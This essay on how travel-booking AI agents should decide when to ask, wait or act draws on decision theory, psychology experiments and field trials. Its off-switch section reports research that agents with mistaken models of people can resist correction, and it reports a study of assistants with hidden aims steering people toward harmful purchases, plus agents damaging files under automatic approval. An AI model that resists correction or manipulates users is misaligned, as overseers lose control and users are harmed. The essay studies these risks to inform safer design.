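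A more annoying question narrows the range in which the agent should ask. If asking loses 4 points, the agent should ask about the refundable booking only between 0.4 and 0.8. If it loses more than about 6.7 points, asking is never the best choice and the agent goes back to the single threshold of 2/3. For the non-refundable booking, a question can be worth asking if it loses less than 9 points.

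Horvitz built these thresholds into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want her calendar. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. At a low probability it did nothing, in the middle range it asked whether she wanted the calendar, and at a high probability it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit or save. Users could set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

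LookOut could also do part of a job, such as showing the relevant week when it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, instead of guessing. A travel-booking agent could hold a refundable room near the meeting and leave the flight open. LookOut also delayed its offers of help, because users spent more time reading long messages before they wanted the calendar. Horvitz reports data on this delay but doesn't compare LookOut's thresholds with a simpler rule, so the case for the thresholds is mainly theoretical.

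His analysis covers one decision at a time, but booking a trip takes many steps. An agent that enters Wednesday instead of Tuesday in the flight search will then choose hotel nights and a taxi for the wrong day. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks that included planning a trip. When something had gone wrong, the participants typically read the agent's history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the later steps redone. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check each step.

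Zhou and colleagues' model places checks where they minimise the total expected time, including time spent redoing work. In a test with 48 people, participants finished about 14 percent faster with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 preferred them. But the model minimises only time, and redoing a step doesn't recover the money spent on a non-refundable ticket. A purchase like that needs its own check, regardless of where the others fall.

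### When the user does not answer

The traveller may be asleep or on a plane when the question arrives. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe agents that plan for this. They developed the method for Electric Elves, a group of office assistants, after a fixed time-out had led one of them to cancel a weekly meeting by mistake. Their agent chooses a whole sequence in advance, such as asking the user, waiting until a deadline T and then deciding for itself. The expected utility of that sequence is

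EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_agent − W(T)]

where P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, S(T) is the chance that no answer has come by T, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or the agent, and W is the cost of having waited. The first term covers the cases where she answers in time, and the second covers those where the agent has to decide.

Suppose the traveller's own choice of flight is worth 10 points and the agent's guess is worth 6. Each hour, there is a 50% chance that she answers the agent. Waiting reduces the value by 1 point in the first hour, 1 in the second and 3 in the third, because seats are selling. The expected value is 6 points if the agent books at once, 7 if it waits up to one hour, 7.5 for two hours and 7.25 for three. Each extra hour brings a 50% chance of a 4-point improvement, worth 2 points on average, so the agent should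 keep waiting as long as the next hour would reduce the value by less than 2 points.

The deadline should be different for another traveller, or for the same one on an overnight flight. If the chance of an answer is only 10 percent an hour, waiting another hour is worth 0.4 points and the agent should book immediately. If each hour of waiting lost 1 point and the chance of an answer stayed at one half, the agent should keep waiting indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that was right to ask has no reason to take the decision back if the loss from waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant.

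The agent can also buy time. If it pays a fee c at time s to postpone the deadline by v, the cost of waiting until a later time t becomes

W(s) + c + [W(t − v) − W(s − v)]

Suppose that after two hours without an answer, the airline offers to hold the fare, so that waiting again reduces the value by 1 point an hour for the next two hours. The agent is then in the same position as at the start, with an expected value of 7.5 points from that moment on, compared with 6 for booking straight away. The hold is therefore worth up to 1.5 points. Scerri and colleagues found that, in one version of their model, postponing helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high, because extra time makes little difference if the user can't be reached or is about to reply anyway.

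A sequence may include other people too. If the traveller doesn't answer, the agent could ask the colleague organising the Lisbon meeting, who knows when it starts but probably not whether she would mind a layover. The agent would need to estimate how good the colleague's choice would be and how soon he would reply. These estimates are the method's weak point, again because she travels so rarely.

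### Why an unsure agent gains by deferring

So far the user's authority has depended on what the agent calculates. Could the agent ever have a reason to keep her out of a decision? *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with three options. It can act at once, which gives the person a utility of U; switch itself off, which gives her 0; or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise her utility, but it is uncertain what U is.

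If the person is rational, she allows the action only when U is above zero. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least max(E[U], 0), the best the robot can do alone. Suppose the travel agent is 95 percent sure about the non-refundable booking. Booking at once is worth 9.5 − 4.5, or 5 points. Showing it to the traveller first is worth 9.5, because she stops the bad bookings. Letting her decide therefore gains 4.5 points, even though the agent's confidence passed the 0.9 threshold. The game doesn't subtract any points for interrupting her. If it did, the agent should ask if the interruption lost fewer than 4.5 points, which agrees with Horvitz's analysis.

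The gain shrinks when the user makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision equally often for good and bad bookings. An agent that is 95 percent sure still does better to let her decide unless she is wrong more than about 32 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it does better alone once she is wrong more than about 8 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that its gain from deferring is

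Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where E[π′] is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions follow her interests. The second is what it would expect to lose if she pressed the switch at random.

An agent's overconfidence is more dangerous than the user's errors. Suppose the agent thinks it is 99 percent sure but is right only 80 percent of the time, and the traveller errs in 10 percent of cases. By its own estimate, the agent should book without her, but doing so loses an average of 10 points per booking. Letting her decide would gain an average of 5.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an underconfident agent is of little use, so making the agent doubt everything isn't the solution.

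In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when people err, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows their literal orders, but that its performance suffers if its model of them is wrong. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Ryan Carey found that an agent with mistaken assumptions about a person's values or rationality can still resist correction. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent that observes everything the person observes has no incentive to defer, and that giving the person more information can weaken the agent's incentive to defer. A traveller usually knows something her agent doesn't, such as whether her son is coming, so the agent often has good reason to defer. But a designer shouldn't rely on that incentive alone. A payment system that releases money only with the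 traveller's approval works whatever the agent believes.

### What the agent may do without asking

Designers also have to set some limits before the agent knows the details of any trip. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels by the role that is left to the user. For the Lisbon trip they might look like this:

- As an operator, she plans the trip and has the agent summarise fares when she wants it to.
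- As a collaborator, she edits a shared plan, perhaps choosing the hotel herself while the agent looks for flights.
- As a consultant, she tells the agent what she wants when it asks, and the agent does the planning.
- As an approver, she confirms important steps such as payment and supplies passwords.
- As an observer, she can read a log of what the agent does and shut it down, but can't otherwise intervene.

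Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, so even a very capable agent can consult its user before every action. But a single level seems too coarse for a whole trip. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks by several features, including how easily someone can undo the result and how much success depends on preference. Irreversible tasks call for stricter limits on authority, and subjective ones for repeated feedback from a person. By that standard, the agent could compare fares unsupervised, consult the traveller about the hotel and get her approval before buying a non-refundable ticket.

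Designers can combine several kinds of limits and safeguards:

| Design choice | Error it reduces | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope of authority | Actions outside the task, such as moving the meeting to suit a cheap flight | She has to step in when the trip needs something she didn't foresee |
| Spending limit | Large losses from one mistake | The agent can't book a good trip just above the limit |
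| Approval before commitment | Purchases she would have rejected | Interruptions, and fares that sell out while she decides |
| Short list instead of a single pick | Wrong guesses about her taste | Time spent comparing |
| Reversible bookings | Lasting harm from a mistake or a change of plan | Higher prices, and a cancellation deadline to watch |
| Expiry of standing permissions | Actions based on old wishes | Renewing permissions she still wants |
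| Record of reasons | Repeated mistakes and wrong entries in her user model | Time spent reading, and a stored history of her private life |

Scerri and colleagues let users forbid particular actions or results, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The program then also avoided earlier steps that might have led to them. Similarly, an agent forbidden to buy a late flight should also avoid booking a room that only a late flight would suit. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it should pass on less authority than it has. For example, a hotel-search agent needs the dates and the budget but not the traveller's card. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a formal way to narrow permissions this way.

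*Spending limits.* Price is a poor measure of risk. A $900 room with free cancellation puts less money at risk than a $300 room without it, but a $500 limit blocks the first and allows the second. A limit on the amount she can't get back would fit the threshold analysis better, since that amount is a large part of what a wrong booking costs. The limit should also apply to the whole trip, because otherwise the agent could make five small mistakes that each stay under it.

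*Reversibility.* In the worked case, a refundable booking reduces the loss from a mistake by 70 points. If the agent books without asking, that protection is worth 3.5 points on average when the agent is 95 percent sure and 0.7 when it is 99 percent sure. If a refundable fare adds more than this to the price, it isn't worth buying solely as protection against the agent's errors. A traveller who approves the booking first and never makes a mistake doesn't need that protection, although she may still want a refund in case her son falls ill. Approval and reversibility are partial substitutes, so using both on every booking is wasteful.

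*A short list or a single pick.* In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a user acting as approver sees one choice and can reject it, while a user acting as consultant is asked what she wants. The single pick is quicker. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. So a traveller's approval of the only hotel on the screen is weak evidence that she preferred it. That is another reason to show her a short list when the agent can't rank its leading options.

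*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that names the owner and the agent and expires at a set time, though the owner can revoke it sooner. For the Lisbon trip, permission to buy flights could expire once the return ticket is booked, but permission to rebook after a cancellation should last until the traveller is home. If both expired on the same date, a delay that kept her in Lisbon overnight could leave her without the agent's help.

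Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what actually drove its actions. A useful record of a decision would therefore consist mainly of things the traveller can check: the options available, their prices at the time, and the stored preference the agent used to choose between them. If the entry reads "avoids early flights, from one edit in March", she can correct it. The record doesn't prevent the first mistake, so it can't replace asking for her approval when a mistake would be expensive.

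### When approval becomes automatic

Approval only helps if the user reads what she approves. In the 95 percent case, it gained the traveller 4.5 points because she stopped every bad booking. If she stops only a share r of them and approves all the good ones, she gains 4.5r points minus the loss from being interrupted. If the interruption takes away half a point, she has to catch more than one bad booking in nine for the approval screen to be worthwhile. If she approves everything, she is half a point worse off than she would be without the screen.

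Mitchell and colleagues argue that frequent requests lead users to approve one prompt after another and stop paying attention, and that long use of automation also weakens the skills they need to notice errors. Their position paper draws on research into several kinds of automation, much of it involving work such as programming. A traveller may have fewer skills to lose, but she can lose track of a plan she no longer makes herself.

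Some direct evidence of the problem comes from agents that work with files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of damage and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt included too little information for the user to judge the effect (some reports fell into both groups). Reports of damage leave out cases where a user read a prompt and prevented the damage, so these numbers can't show how often approval fails.

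People who let an agent act with automatic approval may still be supervising it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of checking each step. That works for a task the user can watch and stop, but it helps little when the agent buys a ticket in two seconds.

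*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so it isn't enough to show that the user wants the same decision in future. If the travel agent raised its estimate of p after every approval, it would eventually pass the threshold for acting alone because its user was approving requests without reading them.

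The obvious remedy is to ask less often and make each request more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, "Approve $170 for a hotel in central Lisbon" looks harmless unless the traveller remembers that her flight lands near midnight.

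For this trip, the agent could search and hold refundable rooms without asking, then request one approval just before the first payment she can't recover. The screen would show the flight and hotel together, the total cost, the time between landing and the meeting, and what she could still cancel. It should also let her change the plan. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a version of this in Amazon's agent platform, which can ask for simple confirmation or return control to a person who changes the details before the agent proceeds. A single approval for the whole trip requires more attention at that moment, and a careless click would approve every booking, so the payment system should refuse any charge that differs from what she saw.

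## Laboratory experiments: people form preferences while choosing

The learning methods described so far treat a traveller's answer as a measurement of a preference she already has. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have tested that assumption by asking people about the same options in two ways. If people already have a preference, their two answers should agree.

### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of bets such as these:

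- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

On average the two bets pay almost the same, about $3.95. The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. A student who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they asked a higher price for the risky one 83 percent of the time.

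These bets were imaginary, so the students may not have tried very hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments, one of them with real money:

| Experiment | People | Chose the safe bet, then priced the risky one higher | Chose the risky bet, then priced the safe one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% of safe choices | 6% of risky choices |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
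| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |

If careless answers had caused the reversals, the two kinds should have been about equally common. The imbalance was smaller with buying prices, probably because people name lower prices when buying and so overprice the risky bets less.

In the experiment with real money, the students played the bets on a roulette wheel and could win up to $8. They made each choice three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last one. Afterwards he interviewed the eleven students who had reversed and pressed them to make their answers agree. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed one only after he described a money pump, in which he could sell them the risky bet at their own price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that back for less, and start again. The other two insisted that their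 original answers were how they really felt. This money pump exploits a contradiction in a person's answers, unlike those in the theory of incomparable options, which exploit gaps in a ranking.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Across the 49 pairs in the experiment that used buying prices, a bigger prize on the risky bet raised its price but didn't affect how often people chose it. The possible losses affected choices but not prices. One student said his view of the risky bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

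If this was right, it contradicted economists' theory of demand, which assumes that people have a ranking and act on it. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They changed the procedure and the incentives to rule out ordinary explanations such as low stakes, but the reversals still occurred, as Collins and James (2015) recount.

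Experience with gambling didn't eliminate preference reversals either. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, patrons of a Las Vegas casino reversed their preferences much as the students had. Markets have been more effective at reducing reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied the same kind of decision inside and outside markets, with repetition and feedback, and Collins and James credit Grether and Cox with reducing the number of reversals.

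Preference reversal may come partly from comparing gambles rather than from pricing them. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports experiments in which people who evaluated gambles separately favoured the riskier ones, whether they were choosing or setting a price.

A booking agent can ask a traveller which of two hotels she prefers, or how much she would pay for each. These experiments used bets, so they can't show how often the two answers would conflict for hotels. But an agent that combines both kinds of answer into one utility function assumes that they measure the same thing, and for bets they plainly don't. The interviews by Chajewska and colleagues also used bets, in the form of standard gambles.

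### Seen alone or side by side

People's preferences can also reverse when the question stays the same and only the number of options changes. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the dictionary that looked new tended to offer more.

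In another of Hsee's studies, 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would use an unfamiliar language called KY. Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the one who had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and $31,200 to the one who had written 10 programs and had a 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with high grades.

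Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. The students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. An attribute like that has little influence when people see one option and much more when they can compare options.

If this is right, telling people what counts as a good value should stop the reversal. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe a test of that with 202 students and two CD players. One player held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003 percent, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent. Every student knew that less distortion was better, but only some learned that most players fall between 0.002 and 0.012 percent. These are the average prices they offered:

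| Distortion range | Players shown | 5 discs, clearer sound | 20 discs, poorer sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Both | $228 | $204 |
| Not given | One | $212 | $256 |
| Given | Both | $222 | $186 |
| Given | One | $222 | $177 |

Adding one sentence about the range made the reversal disappear. Hsee and colleagues found the same sensitivity to range information when 294 students rated a university applicant based on her score on an unfamiliar test. When students had no information about the scores, raising hers from 1,100 to 1,400 increased the average rating from 5.1 to 5.8 out of 10. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the same change increased the rating from 3.0 to 8.3.

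Travellers see many numbers like this. A hotel's noise rating means little to someone who has never seen another, and even a price can be hard to judge. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a $50 room in a country where the traveller doesn't know hotel prices. If our traveller's agent shows her only the guesthouse, she may turn it down because of a worn carpet in the photograph. If the agent had also shown her a hotel that costs $20 more and has no garden, the carpet might not have bothered her.

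The side-by-side answer isn't necessarily the true one. She will sleep in only one of the rooms, and once there she may never notice a difference that looked important in a table, such as 19 square metres against 22. Comparing noise ratings probably tells her something useful, but comparing such similar sizes may only worry her.

Adding something to an offer can make it less attractive. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets preferred the bigger one. A booking agent might similarly make a good package less attractive by adding a free but badly reviewed airport shuttle.

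### Decoys and defaults

Suppose the traveller is choosing between the $482 flight that lands at 3 p.m. and the $430 flight that lands at 9 p.m. A travel site adds a third flight, which costs $495 and lands at 4 p.m. Nobody should want it, because it is worse than the 3 p.m. flight on both price and time, but it does land earlier than the 9 p.m. flight. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an option like this, called a decoy, makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it. An additive utility function can't produce this result, because the scores of the original flights don't depend on what else is on the screen.

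The attraction effect did not appear when researchers tested it on real flight searches. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options*, added decoys to the recommended itineraries on a flight comparison site, in an experiment that covered more than 140,000 searches. The experiment tested only one site and one way of placing the decoy, so the laboratory findings may still hold where people study a short list closely. Either way, an agent avoids the problem if it discards dominated flights before it shows a list.

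Defaults, meaning whatever happens if a person does nothing, seem to have more influence. In a 2003 paper, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein described asking 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82 percent stayed in. When they had to pick an answer with nothing preselected, 79 percent agreed.

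People may leave a default in place to save effort or because they read it as advice, and a booking agent can't distinguish the two from the click. If the agent preselects the refundable fare and the traveller leaves it there, that is weak evidence of how much she values a refund, so the agent shouldn't raise its estimate much.

### Fitting the method to the effort

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed an account in the early 1990s that links many of these results. In their account, people have several ways of making a decision, and they pick one by balancing how good the choice is likely to be against how much work it takes. Weighing every attribute carefully is accurate but slow. When people have many options or little time, they use shortcuts that ignore some information.

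The three Monday flights that passed the agent's first check cost $560 (landing at noon), $482 (3 p.m.) and $430 (9 p.m.). A traveller who would pay $15 for each hour earlier she lands should pick the 3 p.m. flight if she works out the whole trade-off. If she is tired and just takes the cheapest, she picks the 9 p.m. flight. If she starts by ruling out everything that lands after 2 p.m., she picks the noon flight. Her feelings about money and time are the same in all three cases, but an agent that saw only the bookings would infer three different values for an hour of her time.

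The display matters because it changes how much work each method of choosing takes. *Agents to the Rescue?* (West, Ariely and colleagues, 1999) reviews several demonstrations. When a supermarket listed unit prices together, from cheapest to most expensive, shoppers chose differently. In an experiment with online wine shops, buyers were most sensitive to price when prices were easy to process and quality information was hard to process. Making quality easier to look up reduced their sensitivity to price. Buyers took wine home, and those who had easy access to quality information said they were happier with what they had bought.

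That last finding suggests that some displays lead to better choices, not just different ones. Other displays are harder to defend. West and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a single brief exposure to a web page's background pattern made some product attributes seem more important and changed what people chose.

More information doesn't always increase sales either. UNSW BusinessThink's *Finding the sweet spot for online product recommendation sales* reports on an experiment covering 71,807 shopping sessions, in which recommendations that showed only a price or only a review led to more sales than those that showed both or neither. Sales would matter more to a shop than they should to a traveller, because they don't show whether the buyers chose well.

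West and colleagues borrow a comparison from Payne, Bettman and David Schkade, who say that finding out what people want is more like architecture, which builds something, than archaeology, which uncovers what is already there. The person and the interviewer build a preference together, and a careful interviewer can help produce one that the person will still defend the next day.

### When software does the asking

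Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray tested whether a shopping agent's questions shape what people want. An agent can't ask about every attribute of a product, so its designer has to leave some out. The researchers varied which attributes the agent asked about and kept everything else equal. When shoppers decided what to buy, they gave more importance to the attributes the agent had asked about. The effect also appeared in later choices they made without an agent.

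If an expert asks about the weight of a tent, a shopper could reasonably infer that weight probably matters. In the same way, an agent that asks about price and arrival time may make a traveller care about both, and her next booking may then confirm the agent's model of her. The experiment can show that the questions changed people's choices, but not whether the shoppers ended up worse off, since some of them may simply have learned what to look for.

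Asking people for weights has a related weakness. Scholz, Dorner and colleagues (2016) point out that shoppers often don't know the range of values available for an attribute, which makes the weights they state less reliable. For example, "price matters more to me than location" means something different when hotels differ by $10 a night than when they differ by $200.

Faltings, Pu and Zhang, in *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, give an example of how a fixed question can mislead even when the user answers it honestly. A traveller needs to arrive by 3 p.m. When the booking tool asks when he wants to leave, he says 10 a.m. because he believes the trip involves a change of planes and takes about five hours. The tool never shows him a new direct flight that leaves at 12:30 and lands at 2:30.

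In their alternative, which they call *example critiquing*, the agent shows the user complete trips and learns from her objections. The user can withdraw an earlier objection without starting again.

Viappiani, Faltings and Pu tested this kind of program in 2006 with people looking for student housing. Some filled in a form and got a list of matches, while others criticised examples. Afterwards, participants could look through all the housing on offer and change their minds. Example critiquing was almost three times as accurate as the form, measured by how many people had already found the place they liked best, and took only slightly more effort.

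This is good evidence that people are more satisfied with what they find by reacting to examples. It is weaker evidence that the program uncovered preferences they already had, because accuracy was measured against the participants' final choice, which they made after the program had influenced them. Viappiani and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier paper on personal agents that such a dialogue can guide the user in a particular direction.

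The options an agent leaves out matter as much as those it shows. Ariely notes that if the agent's screening rule closely matches a shopper's tastes, she can look at only a few options and choose almost as well as if she had seen them all. If the match is poor, she may form a preference among flights that she would have rejected had she seen the rest.

The steering described so far has been a side effect. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* describes recommendation programs that help buyers while also working for sellers. A conversation gives a seller many more ways to influence a buyer than a sorted list does. In 2025 Sahand Sabour and colleagues reported an experiment in which 233 people discussed purchases and personal problems with AI assistants. Some assistants were neutral, and others had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a harmful option. In the purchase decisions,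 roughly 60 percent of people with a manipulative assistant moved towards the harmful option, compared with about 36 percent of those with a neutral one.

Manipulation can account for only the difference between the groups. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people may resist manipulation better when their own money is at stake. Preferences also shifted with the neutral assistant, so they can change during a conversation even when the assistant isn't trying to move them in that direction.

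### When preferences are steadier

People still have preferences of their own. Participants in the CD experiment would always have wanted clearer sound and more discs, but they lacked a way to trade one against the other. Most travellers know they want to arrive before their meeting, and rearranging the screen won't change that. The experiments mostly use options that are close in value, where a small influence can change which one people prefer. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs of bets specifically to produce reversals.

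West and colleagues recommend learning from past choices when a user knows a type of product and has practised choosing it, and using ratings of attributes when she is inexperienced. Ratings take more effort, but they give her a chance to learn about the product and her own tastes. Even for familiar goods, a past choice doesn't show that the user was satisfied. West and colleagues describe a system that the video-rental chain Blockbuster tested and then withdrew, which recommended films based on what customers had rented without asking whether they had liked them.

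The casino patrons show that general experience does not reliably prevent preference reversals. They knew gambling well but probably had little practice in setting a selling price for a bet and finding out whether it was a good one. In the studies where reversals shrank, people either knew the range of an attribute or made repeated decisions with feedback. Someone booking a family trip to Lisbon for the first time has neither advantage, unlike a consultant who flies the same route every Monday, so the wording and layout of her agent's questions are likely to affect her choices more.

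### A question is also an intervention

The value-of-information calculation assumes that an answer changes what the agent knows but not the user's utility function. If asking about breakfast makes breakfast matter more to her, the agent has changed the preference it was trying to measure, and may then satisfy the new one perfectly. Not asking doesn't avoid the problem, since attributes that nobody mentions may get too little weight.

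A designer can still choose questions that constrain the traveller less. "When do you need to be in Lisbon?" is better than "When would you like to leave?" because it doesn't make her guess the timetable. If the agent asks about noise, it should give the noise scores of the quietest and loudest hotels in her price range. It can then show her two or three complete trips that differ in ways she hasn't yet mentioned, without preselecting one.

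The agent should store the question with the answer, alongside the evidence and scope that a good user model already keeps. "Prefers the central hotel; chosen from a list of two, both under $180" is more useful than "prefers central hotels" because it shows that the agent has no evidence about what she would choose at $250.

Before an expensive booking that she can't cancel, the agent could check an important preference by asking about it in a different form. Suppose she has said she would pay $20 to land an hour earlier. The agent can show her a $482 flight at 3 p.m. and a $430 flight at 9 p.m. At $20 an hour, she should easily prefer the earlier flight, which costs $52 more and saves six hours. If she picks the later one, she may have misunderstood the first question, or she may not have a settled view of what an hour is worth. The agent should point out the conflict and let her think about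 it while it holds a refundable fare, rather than average the two answers to about $14 an hour.

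## Field trials of assistants that learned their users

Since 1991 several groups have put assistants that learn from their users into offices and homes. Such an assistant has to work for months, while its user's routines change and some of its questions go unanswered, whereas a person in a laboratory can finish a set of choices between hotels or bets within an hour. Most of the assistants handled meetings, which people arrange far more often than trips, so they had more to learn from than our traveller's agent will have. They still had to decide which past choices to generalise from and when to act on what they had learned.

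### Predicting the details of a meeting

In June 1991 a secretary at Carnegie Mellon University began using the Calendar Apprentice, or CAP, to manage a faculty member's meetings. When the secretary entered one, CAP suggested details such as the meeting's length, location and day of the week. The secretary could accept each suggestion or type something else, and either way CAP gained another example to learn from.

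CAP turned these examples into rules with a *decision tree*, a series of questions that ends in a prediction. The first question might be whether the visitor is a student, and the next whether they are coming alone. One path through the tree then gives the rule "if a student comes alone, book 60 minutes". CAP also had a neural network that competed with the decision tree, according to Maes and Kozierok, but a person can read and check rules much more easily than a network's weights.

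Tom Mitchell and his colleagues, who built CAP, reported in 1994 that it had learned several thousand rules over about five user-years, the combined time of everyone who used it. CAP had been running for only about three years, so it must have had more than one user, though probably not many. It predicted a meeting's location and length more accurately than its start time. It learned from a sliding window of recent meetings, so its accuracy fell when a new semester changed people's timetables and recovered as new meetings replaced the old ones. A designer can give a calendar assistant the semester dates in advance, but can't tell a travel-booking agent in advance when its user will have a baby or change jobs.

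A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the secretary entered. This measure can overstate how much an assistant has learned. If 60 percent of a professor's meetings last an hour, a program that always suggests an hour is right 60 percent of the time without learning anything about particular meetings. CAP's suggestion was also on the screen when the secretary decided, and people often leave a default in place. A match also doesn't show that the professor was happy with the meeting.

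Maes and Kozierok's agents for mail and meetings kept the individual examples instead of turning them into rules, a method called *memory-based learning*. When an invitation arrives, the agent takes four steps:

1. It describes the invitation by a list of features, such as who sent it and how important the user considers that person.
2. It finds the most similar past situations, for example the closest five. Features that have predicted the user's actions well count for more in measuring similarity.
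3. It gives each possible action a score by adding up 1/d for every similar situation in which the user took that action, where d is the distance from the new situation.
4. It predicts the action with the highest score.

Suppose the user accepted three of the five closest invitations, at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and declined the other two, at distances of 1.5 and 2. Accepting scores 2 + 1.25 + 1 = 4.25, and declining scores about 1.17, so the agent predicts that she will accept. It then calculates its confidence as

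confidence = [1 − (d₁/n₁)/(d₂/n₂)] × n/N

where d₁ is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action and n₁ is the number of nearby cases with that action. The numbers d₂ and n₂ are the same for other actions, n is the total number of nearby cases, and N is the number of cases the agent considered. If all five invitations are near enough to count, the confidence is 1 − (0.5/3)/(1.5/2), or about 0.78. The last factor lowers it when the agent has seen few similar situations.

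Keeping the examples also lets the agent explain a suggestion by showing the past invitations it relied on. The user can train it with invented examples, such as dragging a message from a certain person into a folder. When the agent makes a mistake, it stores the right action as a new example and asks her whether one of its ratings, such as the importance of the sender, caused the mistake.

### Acting when the user is silent

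Maes and Kozierok let the user set two confidence thresholds for each kind of action. The agent suggests what to do when its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence is also above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report the user can read later. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the agent in the example would suggest accepting the invitation. A user can choose a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse, as Horvitz's analysis recommends.

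But Horvitz's thresholds apply to probabilities, and this confidence score isn't one. A score of 0.78 doesn't mean the agent is right 78 percent of the time, so the user can't calculate a sensible threshold from how bad a mistake would be for her. Maes and Kozierok suggest showing her a graph of the confidence scores for the agent's past right and wrong predictions, so that she can set thresholds that few wrong predictions would exceed.

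Researchers tested seven scheduling agents on several months' worth of meeting problems from simulated users. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions. The agents were usually confident when they were right and very rarely confident when they were wrong, and the thresholds depend on this difference. Tests on people in the researchers' own office had only begun, and the researchers expected the agents to take longer to learn from people, who are less consistent.

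Real users also fail to answer. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of about 15 agents that began handling some daily coordination for a research group at the University of Southern California on 1 June 2000. Nine people each had a personal agent called Friday, which tracked its user through her calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS device outside it. If she seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday messaged her phone or Palm Pilot to ask whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without her.

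The agents also held a weekly auction to choose who would present at the next project meeting. They tracked visitors' flights and postponed meetings when a plane was late. They picked lunches that other people had rated highly and faxed the orders to nearby restaurants, and the owner of a local Subway said he might have to think about marketing to computers.

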